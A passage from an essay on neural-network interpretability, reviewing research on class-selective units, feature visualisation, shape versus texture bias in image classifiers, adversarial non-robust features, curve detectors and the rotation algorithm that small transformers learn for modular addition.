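So the network did slightly better with less selectivity than it normally learns, and no worse with a third of the usual amount. Accuracy fell only when mean selectivity dropped below about 0.10. On CIFAR-10, a similar network lost only about 2 percentage points when its selectivity was a twentieth of the usual level. But rewarding selectivity reduced ResNet18's accuracy at every strength that Leavitt and Morcos tried, to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$.

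Training could reduce the penalty without removing selectivity by rotating the network's layers, as in Bau and colleagues' experiment. The selectivity would then remain in combinations of units, where the penalty doesn't apply. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos looked for the combinations with the highest selectivity. Stronger penalties reduced this maximum too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. In the other layers, therefore, the selectivity had not merely moved from single units into combinations.

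This is good evidence that image classifiers can generalise without many class-selective units, but weaker evidence that they can do so without nameable units. A unit that responds to wheels is easy to name, but its class selectivity may be fairly low because it is active for cars, buses and bicycles. These results don't rule out the possibility that the penalty encourages such units.

If networks can do without class-selective units, it is odd that ordinary training produces so many. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity in a larger classifier, ResNet-50, over 90 passes through ImageNet (*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*). In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass and fell back over the next few, but in the last group of layers it stayed high.

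They then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers. A strong penalty from the start reduced the network's final accuracy, but made little difference if it began after the first pass or later. A mild penalty did little harm even from the start, which is consistent with Leavitt and Morcos's results. Ranadive and colleagues also found that early and late layers have very similar activations when training begins. They speculate that the network first finds a crude solution, in which later layers rely on class information from earlier ones, and that many selective units in the finished network are left over from this stage.

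The evidence for a useful early role is not conclusive. A strong penalty on selectivity might disrupt an untrained network for other reasons, and rewarding selectivity in the first few passes also reduced accuracy. But if the speculation is right, these units are mostly left over from training by the time the network is finished. Describing them would then help explain how training reached its solution, but would explain much less about how the network classifies a new image.

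### Equal performance, different ease of naming

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos warn that a picture of what activates a unit encourages people to assume that the picture represents the unit's behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that the unit represents the network. Zhou and colleagues' ablations give the second assumption some support. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested the first assumption in experiments with people.

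Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it very little, then picked which of two further photographs activates it more. The experiment covered 767 units from nine image classifiers, and more than 1,900 people took part. When the two photographs came from the extremes of the unit's range, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate models were no easier to understand. Two of the newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, were harder to understand than GoogLeNet, the oldest.

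People also understood the units less well than the 80% suggests. In a slightly harder version of the test, run on two of the models, the photographs came from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, and scores dropped sharply. When the examples were synthetic images from feature visualisation, scores in this harder version were close to chance.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) made a more controlled comparison, using small language models trained on children's stories. In the sparse version, each layer has 8,192 feedforward neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. They compared it with ordinary "dense" models, which have no such limit, and gave each model an auto-interpretability score based on 100 randomly chosen neurons rather than latents.

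| Model | Neurons per layer | Auto-interpretability score (chance is 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, equal validation loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 |

The sparse model and the smaller dense one predict the next word in unseen stories equally well, but the sparse model's neurons are much easier to name. The wide dense model's neurons are also harder to name than the sparse model's, even though it predicts new text better, since validation loss fell as Korznikov and colleagues allowed more neurons to be active. Heap and colleagues found high scores of this kind in random networks, so a sparse model with random weights would be a useful further control.

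Easily named neurons do make the computation easier to follow. Given a story in which hungry Jack goes looking for something, the sparse model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98, and 11 of its 40,960 neurons are enough to reproduce 95% of that probability. One of the 11 responds to hunger, and forcing its activation to a large negative value makes "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reproduce the same share of the probability.

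Korznikov and colleagues also trained dense layers to imitate the sparse ones. Each neuron in the dense copy mixed about 150 of the original neurons, which makes it very hard to name, even though the copy learned its computation from the sparse layers. A unit without a good name may therefore be part of a computation that generalises well. Good names may let a researcher describe the computation briefly and test that description by ablation, but the researcher still has to check whether the computation gives the right answers on new inputs.

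## The edges-to-objects account of image classifiers

Researchers usually name an image classifier's units as part of a larger account, in which successive layers detect edges, then textures, then parts and whole objects. This account is easier to test than a list of names because it implies something about how the whole network behaves. A network that recognises cats by assembling ears, legs and tails should depend on the cat's shape, and changing the fur should have little effect.

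### Where the account came from

Much of the early evidence comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. To find out what a channel responds to, they took one of its activations, set all the others in that layer to zero, and ran the network's operations backwards to the pixels. This gives a rough sketch of what in the photograph produced the activation. They made these sketches for the nine strongest activations of each channel in a random sample.

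The sketches showed corners and combinations of edges and colours in layer 2, textures such as mesh in layer 3, dogs' faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and entire objects in layer 5, such as keyboards and dogs in various poses. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton described convolutional networks in the same way in a 2015 review, writing that later layers "detect objects as combinations of these parts".

Some of Zeiler and Fergus's examples fit the account less well. The photographs that most activated one layer-5 channel seemed to have little in common, but the sketches showed that the channel was responding to grass in the background. They also slid a grey square over photographs and recorded how the classifier's output changed. Hiding a Pomeranian's face sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian", and if a nearby ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a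 car, the most active layer-5 channel responded to text on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel, so a channel's activation was not a reliable guide to its importance.

The sketches also revealed faults in the first two layers of an earlier network, and correcting these faults improved its accuracy.

Later work relied more on feature visualisation, which synthesises an image instead of tracing an activation back through a real one. If $a(x)$ is a unit's activation on image $x$, the method looks for

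$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

where $R(x)$ penalises images that look unnatural. As *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter, describes, the search starts from random noise, and the researcher may shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly between steps to keep the result clean. Olah and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, present the technique as a way to find out what a network is looking for. Their pictures of GoogLeNet did much to popularise the progression from edges to objects. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues went on to study the connections between units. One of their examples is a car unit that has positive weights from a window detector in the upper part of its field and from a wheel detector in the lower part.

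The penalty $R$ affects what the pictures show. According to an article by Explainable Intelligent Systems, a research project, much of the tuning is meant to remove high-frequency patterns, such as stripes too fine for people to notice. Units often respond strongly to these patterns. Researchers remove them because they make the pictures hard to understand, so their absence from the pictures doesn't show that the network ignores them in photographs.

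### Buckner's argument from abstraction

The philosopher Cameron Buckner has made the most ambitious case that layered processing explains why these networks succeed. *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) starts from nuisance variation, the engineering term for differences, such as in position, size and rotation, that don't affect what an object is. A photo of a chair from the front may share fewer pixels with a photo of the same chair from behind than with a photo of some other object. A successful classifier has to represent the two views of the chair as more similar to each other than to views of other things.

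According to Buckner, convolutional networks do this by alternating two operations. Filters detect a feature at each position, and pooling units then pass on only the largest of several neighbouring activations:

$$m = \max(a_1, a_2, \dots, a_k)$$

The next layer therefore receives only the approximate position of each edge. It can combine edges into angles, the layer above can combine angles into figures, and each round of pooling adds some tolerance to changes in position. By the top of the network, categories that were hard to separate in the pixels are easy to separate. Buckner calls this process transformational abstraction, and defines one format as more abstract than another if it tolerates more of the nuisance variation that matters for the task.

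Buckner accepts that a shallow network with enough units could in principle compute the same function, but claims that nobody could train one to do so in practice. A fully connected layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs needs $m \times n$ weights, whereas a filter that covers only a few of the inputs needs far fewer connections and reuses the same weights at every position. Reusing weights builds in the assumption that an object's exact position doesn't affect its category. This assumption holds for most categories, so it helps the network to generalise.

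This is a much better explanation than a list of unit names, because it combines a fact about the architecture with a fact about the world. The memorisation experiments by Zhang and colleagues offer some support, since their convolutional networks did much better on new photographs than their fully connected one, though the networks also differed in other ways, so convolution may not account for the whole difference. The same architectures failed on new photographs after training on random labels, so the architecture alone is not enough. Buckner's argument allows for this, since it also requires the categories to have regularities that a network can learn.

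But the argument doesn't show that networks assemble objects from parts. Pooling discards some information about where things are, and that would help a network that recognises fur anywhere in the picture at least as much as one that recognises how a cat's legs are arranged. So Buckner's explanation could be right even if the edges-to-objects account is wrong.

### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested the prediction about shape directly in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional neural networks). They used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface appearance of another, to make pictures in which shape and texture indicate different categories. One has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

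There were 1,280 such pictures, covering 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. Geirhos and colleagues made them only from objects and textures that all four networks in the study had classified correctly. People saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons, and the instructions didn't mention shape or texture. The shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

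$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The measure leaves out answers that match neither cue, which were common for both people and networks. Even so, the networks' answers showed the opposite pattern to people's. One of these networks was GoogLeNet, whose visualisations are among the best-known illustrations of the edges-to-objects account.

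The networks were also much worse than people at recognising silhouettes and line drawings. This is weaker evidence because line drawings differ from the training photographs in many ways, and networks tend to do badly on unfamiliar kinds of image whichever cues they use.

Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether the architecture was responsible for the texture bias. They made Stylized-ImageNet by redrawing every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training. So this architecture can learn to rely on shape, but ordinary training on ImageNet leads it to rely on texture.

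The two networks also generalised differently. The figures here are top-5 accuracy, which is how often the correct class is among a network's five highest-scoring guesses. The ordinary network scored 92.9% on ImageNet and 16.4% on Stylized-ImageNet. The network trained on stylised images scored 79.0% on new stylised images. It scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs, which that training did not include, though starting from weights trained on ImageNet may have helped. It was also more robust to almost every kind of distortion Geirhos and colleagues tried, except blurring.

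These results make "shape" and "texture" more useful labels than most. They identify a difference between two networks with the same architecture, and that difference predicts which new images each will get wrong. But the labels came from changing the input and observing the output, not from inspecting units.

### Recognising objects without arranging their parts

A network could depend on texture and still need to combine information from across the image. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that can't do this. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which each top-level unit receives information from only a small square of the image. The network calculates how strongly each square supports each class, then takes the average:

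$$\text{evidence for class } c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_c(\text{patch}_i)$$

The positions of the patches don't appear in this formula, so the network's output doesn't depend on how they are arranged. Brendel and Bethge point out that five separate wheels would give the network better evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would, which is close to the opposite of assembling an object from its parts.

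In images of 224 by 224 pixels, the top-5 accuracy was 87.6% with patches of 33 by 33 pixels. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, it was 80.5%, about as good as AlexNet. A person would struggle to identify many objects from such small patches.

BagNets are unusually easy to explain because each patch's contribution is a term in the sum. Brendel and Bethge found that one of the best patches of evidence for "tench", a species of fish, showed human fingers against a greenish background. Anglers like to hold up their catch for the camera, so most photographs of tench in ImageNet contain fingers. Together with that fact about the data, the description "fingers against a greenish background" explains why the network recognises new tench photographs from the same source. It also suggests that the network would do worse on tench in a river. "Detects tench" would be a worse description, even though it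 sounds more like an explanation.

That small patches are sufficient doesn't prove that ordinary networks rely on them. Brendel and Bethge therefore compared BagNets with standard classifiers. In one test, they hid several separate patches of an image, first one at a time and then all together. If $\ell(x)$ is the evidence for a class and $\delta_i$ is the change that hides patch $i$, then a BagNet satisfies

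$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

as long as the hidden patches are far enough apart. The loss from hiding all of them equals the sum of the separate losses, because no patch affects the value of another. VGG-16 came close to this pattern for patches more than about 30 pixels apart. On images that kept the local textures but scrambled the overall shape, its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Deeper and more accurate networks, such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, showed stronger interactions between distant parts of the image.

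Chapman (2025), a writer on AI and philosophy, concludes from work of this kind that image classifiers get their power from checking in parallel for a vast number of simple, shallow patterns. This is true of BagNets by construction, and it seems to be a good approximation for VGG-16. It fits deeper networks less well, and it can't be true of every network that generalises. On Stylized-ImageNet, a full ResNet-50 reached a top-5 accuracy of 79.0%, while a BagNet with patches of 9 by 9 pixels reached only 10.0%, compared with 70.0% on ordinary photographs. So some tasks require information from larger areas of the image, and a standard architecture can learn to use it.

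Chapman's reading is also a feature description, so it explains success on new photographs only if the patterns are still associated with the same classes in those photographs. A network that memorised its training set might also work by checking for vast numbers of patterns.

### Later corrections

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the pictures of cats with elephant skin misled people about what networks rely on. They identify three problems. The "texture" included colours and fragments of shape, such as contours. It covered the background as well as the object, so more of the image matched the texture category than the shape category. And the icons people clicked to answer were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards choosing by shape.

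They also make the more general point that when two cues conflict, a network may follow the more conspicuous one, even if it relies more on the other in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each observer kept.

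| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50's performance dropped by far the most when local shape was removed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that this may have looked like reliance on texture in the earlier experiment. Better training considerably reduced the reliance on local shape with the same architecture. CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, was the closest to humans.

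Comparing columns is less reliable than comparing rows, because the interventions differ in strength. In a check on 800 images, the texture filter left about 52% of the original texture by Burgert and colleagues' measure, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on texture and shape would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffle. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. But these problems apply to every network in the table, so they can't easily explain why one ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy and another kept 62%.

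Very large models have also come closer to human behaviour on the original test. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Dehghani and colleagues reported a shape bias of 87% for their largest model. (A vision transformer divides an image into patches and can relate distant patches to each other from its first layer.) The strong preference for texture is therefore specific to certain networks trained in certain ways.

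The corrections only partly restore the edges-to-objects account. Relying on local shape is consistent with detecting eyes, wheels and beaks, but it doesn't show that a network uses their arrangement. Disrupting the global arrangement reduced even the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by only about a sixth. The cue a network relies on most also depends on the task. In the same study, networks trained on medical images tended to depend more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Many kinds of land, such as fields and residential areas, are easier to recognise by texture than by outline.

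It is also unclear how much a preference for shape explains good generalisation. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier findings that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts generalisation, and that training on stylised images may improve robustness for reasons unrelated to shape.

### Patterns that people can't see

Shape, texture and colour are cues that people can recognise, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks can also generalise from patterns people can't see. They started with adversarial examples, which are images with a tiny, deliberate change that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. They suspected that these changes often alter something that really does help to predict the class, whereas many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as glitches.

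They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero and its variance is 1. For a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an adversary has made the most damaging small change $\delta$ to each image:

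$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is called "non-robust". An ordinary loss function rewards any useful feature, whether it is robust, such as the presence of ears, or non-robust.

To test whether non-robust features are enough to generalise, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which they were the only useful features. For each image $x$ they picked a target class $t$ and made a change, no larger than a small limit $\varepsilon$, that led an ordinary classifier to answer $t$:

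$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(x', t)$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss for the answer $t$. They then labelled the changed image as $t$. A picture that still looks exactly like a dog might now have the label "cat", and to a person the whole training set appears to be mislabelled.

In one version they chose the target class at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule that, for example, made every dog a "cat". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

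| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that learned from visible features would learn to label things that look like dogs as cats, and would then get real dogs wrong. Anything it gets right must come from features people can't see that point towards the new label. In the random version, a little visible information might survive, and Gabriel Goh's follow-up found that it could account for a little of the accuracy. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirms that networks trained on such seemingly mislabelled images do well on the original test data.

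A CIFAR-10 training set with random labels and one with Ilyas and colleagues' random targets would look equally meaningless to a person. Yet only networks trained on the second do better than chance on new images, because the patterns they learn carry over to those images.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five different architectures on images they had changed using a ResNet-50, and these networks too learned to classify ordinary photographs. This makes it less likely that the changes merely encode the original classifier's weights, which the new network then copies. The architectures that learned best from these images were also the most vulnerable to adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50, as we would expect if different networks use similar features of the data.

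The experiment shows that non-robust features can support a good deal of generalisation, but not how much of an ordinary network's 95.3% accuracy depends on them. Some adversarial examples also seem to be real glitches. Ilyas and colleagues mention a set, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, from which networks can't learn to classify ordinary images.

Still, the result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain a standard classifier's success entirely in terms of ears, wheels and fur. These networks have learned something that generalises but that people can't name, whereas random networks have latents that people can name despite having learned nothing. Ilyas and colleagues add that methods which force explanations to look natural can hide the features a network is using. Feature visualisation does this when it penalises high-frequency patterns. Carter, Jain and colleagues report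 in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* that classifiers can be highly confident about patterns that make no sense to people.

Ilyas and colleagues also used a network already trained to resist adversarial changes to make a training set that contained mostly robust features. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier with good accuracy and considerable resistance to such changes. A researcher who wants features that people can recognise may therefore have to influence the training, because a better description of the finished network can't add them.

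### How reliable are the visualisations?

It is also unclear whether the pictures that support the edges-to-objects account show how a network handles photographs at all. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything.

Suppose that unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ responds to doughnuts. The researchers trained a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic image of the kind that appears during feature visualisation. They then added three more units, using a very large constant $k$:

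$$B = \max(0,\ D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\ F - k(1 - E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

On a photograph, $E = 1$, so $B$ is zero and $A$ equals the feather unit. During visualisation, $E = 0$, so $C$ is zero and $A$ equals the doughnut unit. Visualising $A$ therefore produces a picture of a doughnut, which a small modification can change to the Mona Lisa, even though $A$ responds to feathers in every real photograph that $E$ classifies correctly.

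They did this to every unit in the last layer of GoogLeNet, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, which needs no classifier, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly identical pictures without changing the network's accuracy. So two networks can generalise equally well and have completely different visualisations.

Nobody is likely to have tampered with an ordinary network in this way, so the researchers also tested an unmodified GoogLeNet. If a visualisation of the "cat" output shows how the network recognises cats, feeding it back in should activate roughly the same units as a photograph of a cat. The researchers compared the activations in each layer on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was close to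 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, and the visualisation activated units much like those for real cats only in the last third.

This test covered visualisations of output classes, and visualisations of edge or texture units in early layers may be more faithful. It doesn't affect labels based on real photographs, such as Zeiler and Fergus's. But it suggests that a visualisation of a late unit is poor evidence about the sequence of steps by which the network recognises a photograph, and the edges-to-objects account is a claim about that sequence.

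There is a mathematical reason for caution as well. A visualisation shows where a unit's activation is highest, and perhaps where it is lowest. *Don't trust your eyes* proves that for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting these two extremes guarantees a better prediction than always guessing the midpoint, which can be wrong by as much as

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

This result covers the worst case, and feature visualisation may be more reliable for real units. But the problem also seems to arise in practice, since synthetic images gave people little help in the harder test by Zimmermann and colleagues. *Don't trust your eyes* recommends using feature visualisation to suggest ideas and other methods to confirm them.

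### Curve detectors

The best evidence for the edges-to-objects account comes from Cammarata and colleagues, who studied GoogLeNet's curve detectors by reading the weights, without having to rely on pictures. These detectors are a family of units that respond to curved lines at different orientations. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), they traced the connections to these units from the earlier layers. Broadly, a curve unit has positive weights from detectors of short lines that run along its preferred curve, and negative weights from detectors of lines that run against it.

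The researchers then used this description of the connections to set the weights of a small network by hand. The handwritten units responded to curves in much the same way as the learned ones. This is a demanding test, because a label such as "curve detector" doesn't contain enough information to build one, and a vague or mistaken account of the connections would probably have produced units that did something else.

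The work explains how the network computes part of its output. It also explains why the curve units generalise: with these weights, a line that bends in the right way will activate the unit whether or not the picture was in the training data. It doesn't explain why training produced curve detectors, or why GoogLeNet correctly classifies a new photograph of a cat. That classification also depends on what later layers do with the curves and on whether the curves are good evidence of a cat.

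Curve detectors support the first half of the edges-to-objects account, in which units combine edges into slightly larger shapes. But detectors for curves that fit in a small patch would be just as useful to a network that ignores how the patches are arranged. The second half of the account, in which the network arranges parts into objects, needs separate evidence. The car unit in *Zoom In*, which responds to windows above wheels, is one example, but the accuracy that networks retain on shuffled photographs suggests that they can often classify images without such an arrangement.

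## A network that learns modular addition

Researchers have traced nearly the whole computation, from input to answer, in a small network that does modular addition. This is the strongest case for the view that describing a network's internals can explain why the network generalises. In contrast, Cammarata and colleagues traced how GoogLeNet detects curves, but nobody has followed the computation from there to the label "cat".

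The task is to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 20 is 120, which leaves 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer (a small version of the design behind most language models) on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 8 comes after 7. It gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, and its prediction is the answer with the highest score.

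The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this kind of delayed generalisation, which researchers now call grokking. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) reports it in networks trained on images, text and molecules, and also describes ways to train networks on arithmetic without it.

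### Addition by rotation

A clock face adds hours by rotation, and the remainder takes care of itself because the hand comes back round to where it started. Nanda and colleagues found that their network does much the same with 113 positions instead of 12. For a whole number $k$, called a frequency, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding treats $a$ as the angle $A = w_k a$ and represents it by $\cos A$ and $\sin A$, the coordinates of a point on a circle. It does the same for $b$, with the angle $B = w_k b$.
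2. The middle of the network finds the cosine and sine of the combined angle, using the identities
$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$$
$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B$$
3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights rotate back by the angle $w_k c$, using a similar identity:
$$\cos(A+B-w_k c) = \cos(A+B)\cos(w_k c) + \sin(A+B)\sin(w_k c)$$
The result is the same as $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer.
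4. The network adds up the results for a few different values of $k$, and the total is the score for $c$.

Adding 9 and 5 on an ordinary clock illustrates these steps. With 12 positions and $k = 1$, each position is 30° from the next, so 9 is at 270° (cosine 0, sine −1) and 5 is at 150° (cosine −0.87, sine 0.5). Step 2 gives a cosine of $0 \times (-0.87) - (-1) \times 0.5 = 0.5$ and a sine of $(-1) \times (-0.87) + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.87$. The answer 2 is at 60°, which has the same cosine and sine, so its score is $0.5^2 + 0.87^2$, or 1 apart from rounding. The answer 3, at 90°, scores 0.87, and 8, directly opposite 2, scores −1. So 2 scores highest, and it is the correct answer because 14 − 12 = 2.

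The answer 3 came fairly close, and with 113 positions the margin at a single frequency can be tiny. The main network in the study uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 away from the right one scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, but at frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.99. The table shows how the five cosines add up.

| Candidate answer | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
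|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Off by 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| Off by 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| Off by 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No other wrong answer scores higher than 2.59 if the five frequencies count equally. (In the trained network their weights differ somewhat.)

Several checks suggest that the network works this way. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with this sum, the test loss fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$, so the part the description leaves out seems to be mostly noise. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores clearly hurt performance, but removing any other frequency did not. The algorithm also needs only ten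 directions in the last hidden layer, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Without those ten, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. Four more networks with different random starting weights learned the same algorithm, but with different sets of three or four frequencies.

### What happened before test accuracy rose

Nanda and colleagues then used the five frequencies to look back over the training run. They defined two "progress measures":

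- **Restricted loss** is the network's loss when its scores keep only the waves at the five frequencies. It is low if the rotation algorithm is enough to get the answers right.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when the scores keep everything except those waves. It is low if the network can get the training pairs right from memory.

| Passes through the training data | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
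|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

At first the network memorises the training pairs. Over the next 8,000 passes it gradually comes to rely on rotation instead, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly change. Test accuracy jumps at the end of this process, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution, which had been interfering with the answers to new pairs.

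The measures are of limited use for prediction. They depend on frequencies that Nanda and colleagues identified in the trained network, although a version that tries all 56 possible frequencies gives broadly similar curves. Nanda and colleagues also say they can't predict when the jump will come.

### Why the description covers pairs the network never saw

The network after 1,400 passes serves as a control for the finished one. It has the same architecture and training data and fits that data just as well, but it fails on new pairs. Its restricted loss is still high, so the description doesn't apply to it. Nobody seems to have made this kind of comparison for the hidden units of image classifiers trained on true and shuffled labels.

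The description also implies that the answers are right. In the idealised algorithm, the score

$$\text{score}(a, b, c) = \sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

depends on the three numbers only through $a + b - c$. Anyone who checks the 113 possible values of that difference has therefore checked all 12,769 pairs. Whether the training data included 100 + 20 makes no difference to the calculation.

A list of detectors does not imply that the network's answers are correct. The activation of one neuron rises and falls with frequency 42, so "responds to frequency 42" is an accurate label for it. The label would still be accurate if the output weights combined the neurons wrongly and every answer were incorrect. The four-step description specifies how the parts combine, as did the account of GoogLeNet's curve detectors, which was detailed enough for researchers to build them by hand. Unlike that account,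 the four-step description extends to the network's final output.

As with the XOR network, the explanation still depends on knowing the intended task. Here the researchers know it because they wrote the labels.

### Clocks, pizzas and other solutions

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that networks trained on the same addition task can learn different algorithms. They compared two one-layer transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. One used ordinary attention, the mechanism that determines how much each input contributes. In the other, they fixed attention so that every input contributed equally.

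Step 2 above requires multiplying cosines and sines, and attention provides a way to multiply. Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the clock. With fixed attention, the network can only average the two points on the circle before its hidden neurons act. The average lies inside the circle, and for any given sum, all the averages lie on a line through the centre. The network therefore has to work out which line the average is on, a bit like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of topping is on. The two algorithms give slightly different scores:

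$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is close to zero when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle. Their average is then near the centre, where all the lines meet, so the sums are hard to tell apart. The pizza description therefore predicts mistakes on these pairs. To look for them, Zhong and colleagues reduced each network's embedding to a single circle. The fixed-attention network then got only 32.8% of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain values of $a - b$, as the formula predicts. The ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on $a - b$. With three circles, which have their weak points at different values of $a - b$, the fixed-attention network got 91.4%. For a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in that network's scores,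 and the clock formula for about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the clock, while those with weak attention tended to learn the pizza. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. All the networks in this comparison got every held-out pair right.

Different modular addition networks need different descriptions, and researchers can test a network to tell which description fits it. Méloux and colleagues found a different problem in tiny logic networks, where thousands of descriptions fitted a single network. Both algorithms for modular addition give the right answer for unseen pairs, so each explains the success of the networks that use it.

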